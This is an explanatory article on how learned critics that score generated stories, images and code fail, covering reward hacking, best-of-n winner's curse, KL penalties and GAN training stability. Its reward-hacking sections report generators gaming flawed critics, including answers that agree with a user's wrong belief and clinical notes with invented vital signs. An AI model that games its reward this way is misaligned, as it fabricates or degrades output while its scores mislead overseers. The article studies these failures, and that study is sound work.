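# How Learned Critics Fail When They Score Generated Stories, Images and Code

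## How learned critics score creative work, and what failure looks like

A learned critic is a model that scores generated work, such as a story, an image or a program, after learning from examples what good work or human-made work looks like. Developers use the scores to train the model that produces the work, called the generator (or the policy, in reinforcement learning), or to pick the best of several outputs. They rely on critics because people cannot review everything a generator produces during training. This approach fails when the generator starts producing outputs that score well for reasons other than quality. Researchers call this reward hacking, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

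Someone asks a language model for a short story about two sisters selling their late father's boat. It writes 500 words, and a critic scores them 7 out of 10. That score may push the model towards writing more stories like this one, or it may put this draft ahead of another that scored 6, usually without anyone having read either draft.

### Three kinds of critic

A discriminator is trained on two sets of stories, one written by people and one by the generator, and estimates the probability that a new story was written by a person. It needs no quality ratings, so its training data is easy to collect. But its score measures resemblance to human writing rather than quality, because dull stories by people get the same label in training as good ones.

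A reward model (or preference model) learns from choices between outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. They collected 64,832 of these comparisons and trained a language model, which outputs a single number, to predict the choice. Image critics such as ImageReward and HPS learn in much the same way. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoRubric-T2I* that these models learn from pairs, but developers then use them to score one image at a time.

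An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a story and instructions, often a list of criteria, and returns a score. It may not have been trained to judge stories, in which case its standards come from its general training and the wording of the instructions. For images, the judge is a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. Kao and colleagues found such prompted judges up to 10% worse than trained reward models at predicting which image people prefer.

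### From comparisons to a number

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the story the reader preferred, $y_l$ the one the reader rejected, and $D$ the set of recorded comparisons. The critic, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives story $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$ for prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the comparisons. If the critic scores one story one unit above another, it predicts that about 73% of readers will choose the higher-scoring story. The loss is 0.31 when a reader chooses that story and 1.31 when a reader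 chooses the other.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A scale such as "out of ten" is a convention added afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

### How the score reaches the generator

An image's pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the training software can compute how each small change would affect the critic's score. It can then pass this information, called the gradient, back through the critic to adjust the generator's weights. Discriminators train image generators this way, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with reward models.

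Stories mostly rule this out, because a word either changes or it does not. Developers use reinforcement learning instead: the generator writes many stories, the critic scores each one whole, and the training procedure makes the choices behind the high scorers more probable. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

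$P$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_\phi$ is the generator with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes story $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the generator before this training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the generator's own stories. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the generator favours stories the reference would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

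Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it makes the generator less likely to collapse to one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a tightly constrained generator can learn less.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the best generator gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that when the reference would produce two outputs equally often, the ratio of their new probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores. If the critic scores the worse of two such stories one unit higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained generator writes the worse story about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as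 often as the better one.

In best-of-n selection, the generator writes $n$ stories, the critic scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This involves no training, so the generator doesn't change, which makes it the easiest setting for isolating the effects of a critic's errors.

### Why creative work is a hard case

A sum has a right answer, and tests can check at least part of what a program's author wanted, but a critic's score for a story can only be checked against other judgements, and those disagree. In the summarisation project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Those summaries were under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the judges had detailed instructions and a source post to check each one against. Agreement about stories is presumably lower. A Bradley–Terry score also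 reduces disagreement to a single number. If half the readers love a bleak ending and the other half hate it, the bleak and cheerful versions get the same score, as they would if nobody cared how the story ended.

The critic also learns from a tiny sample of what could be written. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) put the number of possible token sequences for the reward models they examined above $10^{2000}$, while a data set such as the summarisation one contains tens of thousands of comparisons. The critic has to extrapolate to score everything else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, attributes the difficulty to developers first estimating the reward from data and then optimising against that estimate, which leads the generator to outputs whose reward is most overestimated.

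### Selecting with a noisy critic

The proxy score is the score used for selection or training. The gold score is a more trusted measure that researchers use to check the proxy, such as ratings from a panel of readers or a stronger model. In a made-up example, the gold score can be true quality.

Let the quality of the generator's stories follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic reports quality plus an error of its own, also normal, with standard deviation 0.5 and no connection to quality. For exactly this situation Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a story with proxy score $s$:

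$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})} = s\cdot\frac{1}{1+0.25} = 0.8\,s$$

On average, a fifth of any high score is luck. The expected highest score among $n$ stories is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, a standard result, multiplied by the scores' standard deviation, $\sqrt{1.25}\approx 1.12$. The last column gives the KL divergence between selected and unselected stories, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a formula Gao and colleagues also use.

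| Stories written (n) | Proxy score of the winner | Expected quality | Gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 5.9 |

On the ten-point scale, if the average story deserves a 5 and one standard deviation is half a point, the highest-scoring of 1,000 stories gets about 6.8 but deserves about 6.45. Statisticians call this gap the winner's curse or optimizer's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for systems that modify themselves and keep whichever change measured best. Reporting the winning story's score as its quality overstates that quality, and the error grows with $n$.

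Yet quality rises in every row, so a widening gap doesn't prove that selection is doing harm. With this kind of error, more selection always helps, and a noisier critic only slows the gain. When the error is as large as the spread in quality, the factor drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

### What turns a gap into a collapse

Suppose the same critic has a flaw that adds four points out of ten (eight standard deviations) to the score of any story that opens with an epigraph from a famous poet, regardless of the rest of the story. One story in a thousand opens this way.

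| Stories written (n) | Proxy score of the winner | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 3.30 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.59 | 1.22 |

With ten drafts the flaw hardly matters. With 1,000 drafts there is a 63% chance that at least one has the epigraph, and that draft wins even if it is mediocre. The critic gives the winner 8.3 out of ten on average, when it deserves 5.6. A developer who had checked the critic by hand on 100 stories would have had about a 90% chance of seeing none with the epigraph.

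*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-$N$ selection depends almost entirely on the quality of the outputs with scores in the top $1/N$. At $N=64$, roughly half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile. A fault confined to the top thousandth of scores usually goes unnoticed until someone draws about a thousand candidates, and it barely changes an accuracy figure averaged over all outputs.

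Theorists describe when selecting for high scores fails in terms of the tail of the critic's error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. A story can get an extraordinary score because it is extraordinarily good or because the critic made a huge error. If the error is normally distributed, huge errors are so improbable that some of the score has to come from quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single huge error is the more likely explanation, so a very high score carries almost no information about quality. Gui and colleagues work this out for quality that has an upper limit and error that is independent of quality. As selection gets stronger, the expected quality of the selected output approaches the maximum under normal error. Under Laplace error, whose tail is exactly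 exponential, it rises to a plateau. Under heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average without selection.

If the critic is noisiest on bad work, even normally distributed error can make the selected output worse than a random pick, because bad outputs produce the most extreme scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a strong case in which large errors fall mainly on poor outputs, so quality approaches its minimum as the proxy score rises.

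A KL penalty keeps the generator near its starting point, but Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail completely when the critic's error is heavy-tailed. The generator can shift a small probability, about $c/t$, onto outputs that score above $t$, which raises the average score by roughly $c$. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence caused by this shift approaches zero as $t$ grows, so the average score can rise without limit while quality stays where it began. The penalty works if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality.

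The evidence so far leans against real critics having heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts for two open reward models and found score distributions that looked light-tailed. Their search for adversarial inputs also found no extreme rewards, but they could not search the whole space, and their models are small by present standards. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer, and all six involved code generation. Choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32, instead of one at random, lowered the share of correct programs by about 16 percentage points.

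Collapse therefore happens without an obvious heavy tail, so the other half of the condition, independence, may be what fails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on quality, and they give an example where this dependence is enough to cause collapse. In it, the critic scores very good and very bad stories exactly right but is noisy about middling ones, with errors that average out to zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling stories.

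Gao and colleagues point to outputs unlike anything in the critic's training data as a source of failure. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the critic learns to reward length, and its scores stay reliable until the generator writes something longer than any labeler saw. Training the generator against the critic produces such outputs more often than chance would, because it favors whatever the critic scores highly.

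*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) measured how much optimizing for a flawed judge can increase a model's errors. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge was an LLM instructed to reward agreement with the user. The generator that is optimal for that judge, computed exactly, was wrong 37.7% of the time. The researchers then corrected the judge using 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but the error rate stayed above 33% because 97% of those answers were right and so revealed little about the judge's bias. When they instead drew the 256 labels from a distribution tilted towards rare, high-scoring answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

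That judge was wrong by design, so the result shows how the failure happens but little about how common it is. A second experiment by the same group is closer to practice. An LLM judge scored clinical notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs. The researchers revised its instructions after labelling eight ordinary notes, then trained a generator on its scores. Completeness scores rose, but the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs also rose, from 1.6% to 19.8%, and a stronger model's rating of the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563. No physician checked the notes.

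### The signature, and whether the critic moves

In every case, the pattern to look for is a proxy score that rises while the gold score falls, as in the epigraph table and the clinical notes. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the two scores diverge. Gao and colleagues traced the full curve for language models, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias later refitted it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the divergence is greatest when the critic learned from few comparisons.

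The proxy score alone cannot reveal the pattern. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that reward and KL divergence, the two curves engineers normally watch, look healthy throughout, and that production teams often skip the separate gold evaluation or run it only at the end.

Whether a failure is detected also depends on the choice of gold score. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator for 400 steps on CLIP alone, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption. The CLIP score rose 7.27%, while two scores from models of human preference, HPS and HP, fell by 2.78% and 4.38%, which looks like the signature of failure. But a third, ICT, rose 6.16%, and in the same paper's tests ICT predicted human choices about as well as HP did (88% each, against 60% for CLIP). A team that checked only ICT would have seen an improvement.

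Cases also differ in whether the critic changes while the generator trains. A frozen critic does not, so the generator can exploit any flaw for as long as training lasts, and its output can move arbitrarily far from the work the critic learned on. A co-trained critic keeps learning from the generator's latest outputs. Discriminators usually work this way, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a version for reward models, in which people keep labelling new samples and the developers periodically retrain the critic on them. Retraining can close off the epigraph trick once someone has labelled a few stories that use it, but according to Gao and colleagues' analysis, it does nothing about the ordinary noise in the first table. It also requires many labels and keeps changing the generator's objective, which causes other problems, including mode collapse, where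 the generator settles on a few kinds of output out of the many it should cover.

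## Why image generators and discriminators fail to settle

When a critic trains alongside a generator, neither model has a fixed objective, because the best change to one depends on the current state of the other. The clearest example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator and a discriminator train together. Training often oscillates, diverges, or leaves the generator producing the same few images.

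*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became one of the dominant ways to generate realistic images. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have since become the foundation of many text-to-image systems (Shirvani, *Image Generation Models*, 2026). GANs are still worth studying because some of their failures are simple enough to calculate by hand.

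### The game and its ideal solution

The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns the probability that it is real. Both train on the same quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random } z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

The first average runs over real images and the second over lists $z$ drawn from the generator's input distribution, $p_z$. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images probabilities near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images probabilities near 0. Training updates the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. The generator does not affect the first term, so it can lower $V$ only by producing images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

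For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be how often image $x$ turns up among real images and $p_g(x)$ how often it turns up among generated ones. That image contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$, which is largest at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

An image three times as common in the real set as in the generated set gets 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, every image gets 0.5. Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ gives what the generator minimises when it faces the best discriminator:

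$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is zero only when they are identical, so $V$ reaches its lowest possible value, $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$, only when the generator matches the data.

Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, but the generator draws cats 90% of the time. The best discriminator scores cat pictures 0.36 and dog pictures 0.83, and $V$ is $-1.18$. Dogs score higher, so the generator lowers $V$ by drawing more of them. In theory, then, a GAN corrects a lack of variety on its own.

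Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator converges to the data if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and training adjusts the distribution $p_g$ itself in small steps. Real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, which changes $p_g$ only indirectly. Perfecting the discriminator at each step would also take too much computation and cause overfitting on a finite data set, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator update with one generator update. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats this version of the game as mostly of theoretical interest. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), $V$ lacks the convex-concave shape in the networks' parameters that classical convergence theorems need.

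### When the discriminator gets too good

Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator can reject them with near certainty. The discriminator's output is $D(x)=\sigma(s(x))$, where the raw score $s(x)$ can be any real number. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the raw score is $-D$. When the discriminator gives a fake a 0.001 probability of being real, the signal that reaches the generator is 0.001 of full strength. The generator therefore gets almost no correction for its worst images, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

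Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The slope is then $1-D$, or 0.999 for the same fake, and the equilibrium of the game doesn't change. But the generator's update also depends on how much the raw score changes when the image changes slightly. If the score is flat around the generated images, the update is zero with either objective.

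A very good discriminator can easily be flat around the generated images. A 256 by 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. Photographs lie on a thin sheet (a low-dimensional manifold) in this space, and generated images lie on another. Arjovsky and Bottou, whose analysis Shirvani summarises, proved that two such sheets barely overlap, so an almost perfect discriminator exists. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then doesn't measure how far apart the sheets are. If the only real image sits at 0 on a line and the generator's only image sits at $\theta$, the divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 1 or 0.001. Arjovsky and Bottou recommended adding noise to both sets of images so that they overlap.

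The Wasserstein GAN of 2017 was another early answer. It belongs to the history of the method now, although researchers still use its successor as a baseline. It replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. In the example with one real image, this distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the generator gets closer. The critic estimates it by solving

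$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \max_{\mathrm{Lip}(c)\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[c(x)]\Big)$$

Here $c$ is a critic that returns a score rather than a probability. The condition $\mathrm{Lip}(c)\le 1$ means that the scores of two images differ by at most the distance between the images, so the score cannot jump abruptly between real and fake.

The condition was hard to enforce. The original method clipped every weight of the critic to a fixed range after each update, which could produce poor images or stop training from converging. A later version, WGAN-GP, instead penalizes the critic whenever the steepness of its score differs from 1. Shirvani reports that it trained stably on a wide variety of networks without tuning. However, a critic whose score always slopes keeps pushing the generator to change even when the generated images are already right.

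### A GAN with two numbers

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the game to one parameter each for the generator and the discriminator. The real data is a single point at 0. The generator always produces the point $\theta$, and the discriminator gives a point $x$ the raw score $\psi x$, so $\psi$ is the slope of the score. In the paper, a high score means fake. The signs below are reversed so that a high score means real, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

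The value of the game is $V = \log\tfrac12 + \log(1-\sigma(\psi\theta))$. With learning rate $h$, a simultaneous gradient step on both parameters gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + h\,\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - h\,\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator sits on the data and the discriminator is flat. Squaring both updates and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

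$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2+\psi_{\text{new}}^2 = \big(1+h^2\sigma(\psi\theta)^2\big)\,(\theta^2+\psi^2)$$

The factor in front is always greater than 1, so every step takes the pair further from the equilibrium, whatever the learning rate or starting point. If $\theta=1$, $\psi=0$ and $h=0.2$, the first step leaves $\theta$ unchanged and moves $\psi$ to $-0.1$, which raises the sum of squares from 1 to 1.01. The table continues the calculation.

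| Step | Generator θ | Discriminator slope ψ | θ² + ψ² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 1.01 | −1.34 |
| 10 | 0.70 | −0.77 | 1.07 | −1.15 |
| 19 | 0.01 | −1.07 | 1.14 | −1.38 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.05 | 1.37 | −1.41 |

At first the discriminator learns that points to the right are fake, and its slope pushes the generator left, towards the data. The slope keeps getting steeper as long as the generator is on the right. At step 19 the generator is almost exactly on the data, but the slope is at its steepest, so the next step carries the generator past. By step 32 the generator is to the left of the data and further from it than when it started, and the discriminator is almost flat and about to tilt the other way.

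Nothing stops the spiral, because when $\theta=0$ the real and generated points coincide, $V$ no longer depends on $\psi$, and no update flattens the discriminator. A lower learning rate only slows the spiral. Near the equilibrium, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ grows by 1% per step at $h=0.2$ and by 0.01% at $h=0.02$, and with infinitely small steps the two parameters circle forever. Updating the two models in turn, as most developers do, gave stable cycles with no sign of convergence in Mescheder and colleagues' tests. Giving the models different learning rates didn't help either. Training with the alternative generator loss, $\log D$, converges in the limit of infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly.

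The last column shows that a developer watching only the loss could not tell a finished generator from one that had barely started. At step 0 the discriminator returns 0.5 for everything and $V$ is exactly at its ideal value, although the generator is a full unit away from the data. By step 10 the generator is closer, but $V$ has moved away from the ideal. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists poor correlation between discriminator loss and perceptual quality among the limitations of GANs, and here it happens with two parameters.

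Wasserstein critics also fail to converge on this example. The best slope jumps from one extreme to the other when $\theta$ changes sign, and a critic that gets a fixed number of updates per generator step can't adjust fast enough. WGAN-GP doesn't converge on it either. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP works in practice and leave the explanation to later research, which is a reason not to read too much into the toy example.

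Mescheder and colleagues argue that this failure matters for images because real photographs lie on thin sheets within the space of possible images. The photographs give the discriminator evidence about how to score images on a sheet. There is no real data off the sheet, so nothing in the loss requires the score to be flat in directions that lead away from it, even when the generator is perfect. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that GAN training converges near the equilibrium if both distributions spread out over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues showed that this result depends on that assumption. They add that data spread very thinly around a sheet technically satisfies the assumption, but training is then so close to pure rotation around the equilibrium that it still behaves badly.

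### Penalising the slope

The obvious remedy is to charge the discriminator for being steep. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple penalties, either of which developers can add to its loss:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_x s(x)$ measures how steeply the raw score changes as the image changes. $R_1$ penalizes steepness at real images, $R_2$ penalizes it at generated ones, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of both penalties. Unlike the penalty in WGAN-GP, both are smallest when the slope is zero, as the equilibrium requires.

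In the two-number game both penalties reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the discriminator's update becomes $\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - h\,(\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\theta + \gamma\psi)$. With the same start, the same learning rate and $\gamma=0.5$, the numbers are:

| Step | Generator θ | Discriminator slope ψ | θ² + ψ² | θ² + ψ² without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
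| 10 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| 19 | 0.36 | −0.48 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| 32 | −0.09 | −0.17 | 0.04 | 1.37 |

The first step is the same because the penalty is zero when the discriminator is flat. After that, the slope never gets steeper than about $-0.52$, so the generator reaches its target more slowly and overshoots only a little, and the pair spirals inward.

According to the formula that Mescheder and colleagues derive for this game, the rotation disappears when $\gamma$ reaches 1, and raising $\gamma$ further slows convergence. At $\gamma=10$, the slowest part of the error shrinks about 20 times more slowly than at $\gamma=1$, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator only a small gradient to learn from.

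For real networks, they proved that either penalty makes the generator and discriminator converge, with the remaining distance to the equilibrium shrinking by at least a constant factor each step. The proof assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly, that the discriminator is powerful enough to detect any departure from the data, and that training starts close enough to the equilibrium with a small enough learning rate. They note that this doesn't establish convergence from an arbitrary starting point.

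In their experiments, training without a penalty on large image sets quickly collapsed to a few kinds of picture, while $R_1$ allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 1024 by 1024 pixel images of faces. Because no measure reliably detects a failure to converge on images, they compared the methods quantitatively on two-dimensional toy data, using four data sets and six network designs. There the two penalties did only slightly better than no penalty or WGAN-GP, a less clear advantage than the theory suggests.

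### Mode collapse and the single boundary

A GAN can also settle on the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 of the "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different values of $z$ into the same image. Researchers now call this mode collapse, where a mode is one kind of output, such as dogs. The collapse can persist even though the best discriminator gives the missing kind a high score, because a real generator has to change one image into another by small adjustments, and most images between a cat picture and a dog picture look like neither. The cat-and-dog calculation, which implies that the collapse shouldn't last, assumes the generator can shift probability directly from cats to dogs.

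Suppose the real set contains only photos A and B, equally often, and the generator has two outputs, both copies of A. With the best discriminator, $V=-0.95$. To cover the data, one output has to change into B. While it is changing, it matches no real photo, so the best discriminator identifies it as generated with certainty, and $V$ rises to $-0.69$. It falls to $-1.39$ only when the output reaches B. A training method that only takes steps that lower $V$ therefore stays with two copies of A.

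Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain the same problem geometrically in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. The classic loss trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. If one boundary separates them all, the loss pushes the generator to move every generated image just past that boundary, and does not penalize it if they all cross at the same place. The paper cites a proof by Sun and colleagues that the classic loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind.

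An older remedy is to show the discriminator several images at once, because a discriminator that scores each image separately can't detect when a generator keeps producing the same good one. Salimans and colleagues gave the discriminator features that measure how similar the images in a batch are, and later face generators used a simplified version. Huang and colleagues report that, on a test with 1,000 kinds of image, the simplified version raised the number of kinds one earlier GAN covered only from 857 to 881.

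Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic paired loss changes the question the discriminator answers. Instead of scoring real and fake images separately, the loss compares a real image with a generated one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}},\; z\sim p_z}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x)-s(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator learns to raise this value and the generator learns to lower it. Apart from the sign, it is the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for reward models, with the real image always the winner. A fake's result depends on how it compares with a particular real image, so passing a fixed threshold isn't enough for it to do well. Huang and colleagues say this keeps a decision boundary near each real image.

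In the example with two photos, one output can be paired with A and the other with B. If both outputs are copies of A, the best discriminator can only guess on the first pair but separates the second perfectly, so the loss is $-0.35$. When the second output leaves A, the discriminator still separates it perfectly from B, and the loss stays at $-0.35$. When that output reaches B, the loss drops to $-0.69$. The loss therefore never rises along this path from collapse to full coverage. This depends on each output keeping the same partner. Averaged over every possible pairing, the loss rises from $-0.35$ to $-0.17$ as the second output leaves A, and in practice training draws new pairs at every step.

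Huang and colleagues also point out that gradient descent may not find a path even when one exists. In the two-number game, the paired loss differs from the classic one only by a constant, so the generator and discriminator spiral outward as before. They prove that adding $R_1$ or $R_2$ restores convergence near the equilibrium, under assumptions much like those of Mescheder and colleagues.

### What R3GAN shows

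Huang and colleagues built R3GAN, an image generator trained with the paired loss and both penalties. They first tried the loss on StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations, or modes. A separate classifier can read the digits, so researchers can count how many modes a generator produces. All four runs used the same small network.

| Loss | Modes covered | KL divergence from an even spread |
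|---|---|---|
| Paired, with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic, with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, with R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Classic, with R1 only | training diverged | – |

Using both penalties together kept training stable with either loss, but among the stable runs only the paired loss produced every combination. The classic loss produced 693. Its KL divergence was also well above the 0.37 it would have had if it had produced those 693 equally often, so it heavily favoured some of them.

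The two failed runs, which used $R_1$ alone, diverged early, and changing $\gamma$ anywhere from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. $R_1$ is sufficient according to both convergence theorems, but they assume that training starts near the equilibrium, and an untrained generator is far from it. $R_1$ keeps the discriminator's slope small around real images, but early fakes look nothing like real images, and the slope around them can grow without limit. In both runs the gradient on generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that a discriminator under $R_1$ alone can memorise the real images.

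The next test was of image quality on FFHQ, a set of face photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. The measure was Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which runs real and generated images through a classifier and compares the statistics of its internal features. Lower scores are better. R3GAN scored 2.75, and StyleGAN2, the established design it started from, scored 3.78. A latent diffusion model scored 4.98 and needed 200 passes through its network per image, compared with one for R3GAN. R3GAN's recall, which estimates how much of the real set's variety a generator covers, was also higher than StyleGAN2's (0.49 against 0.43). On small ImageNet pictures, its recall was slightly lower than that of many diffusion models.

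FID is computed with a learned model, and a generator can exploit it. Two GANs in the same comparison beat R3GAN with FID scores of 2.19 and 1.68, but their discriminators contain a classifier trained on ImageNet, as FID does. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaks the classifier's features into the generator, which improves FID without any improvement that human viewers can see. FID therefore can't provide an independent check on the scores of a discriminator that shares a component with it.

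Huang and colleagues measured how much of the result comes from the loss by changing StyleGAN2 one stage at a time, with a shorter training run for each version.

| Version | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features and tricks | 12.46 |
| The same, with the paired loss and both penalties | 11.65 |
| The same, with a modernised network | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained after the stripping, and the modern network for the rest. Huang and colleagues suspect that the old network limited the new loss, and they argue that a stable loss made it possible to replace the network. That is plausible, but they don't report the modern network with the old loss on faces, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the loss and the network. The stripped version also trained stably with the classic loss and $R_1$, the combination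 that diverged on StackedMNIST, so whether $R_1$ is enough evidently depends on the network and the data as well.

Huang and colleagues' results support a weaker version of their larger claim that GANs need not be hard to train. One fairly simple recipe worked across several image sets without the usual tricks, and it covered all 1,000 modes in a test where StyleGAN2 covers 940. But they report that training often fails without gradient penalties, or with a high learning rate, momentum or normalisation layers. After removing StyleGAN2's tricks, they had to lower the learning rate by a factor of 50, and they also tuned the settings of the final model. Their proof covers only the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and in their experiment its predictions of which runs would survive were wrong. The largest ImageNet pictures they tried were 64 by 64 pixels, and they hadn't tested text-to-image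 generation.

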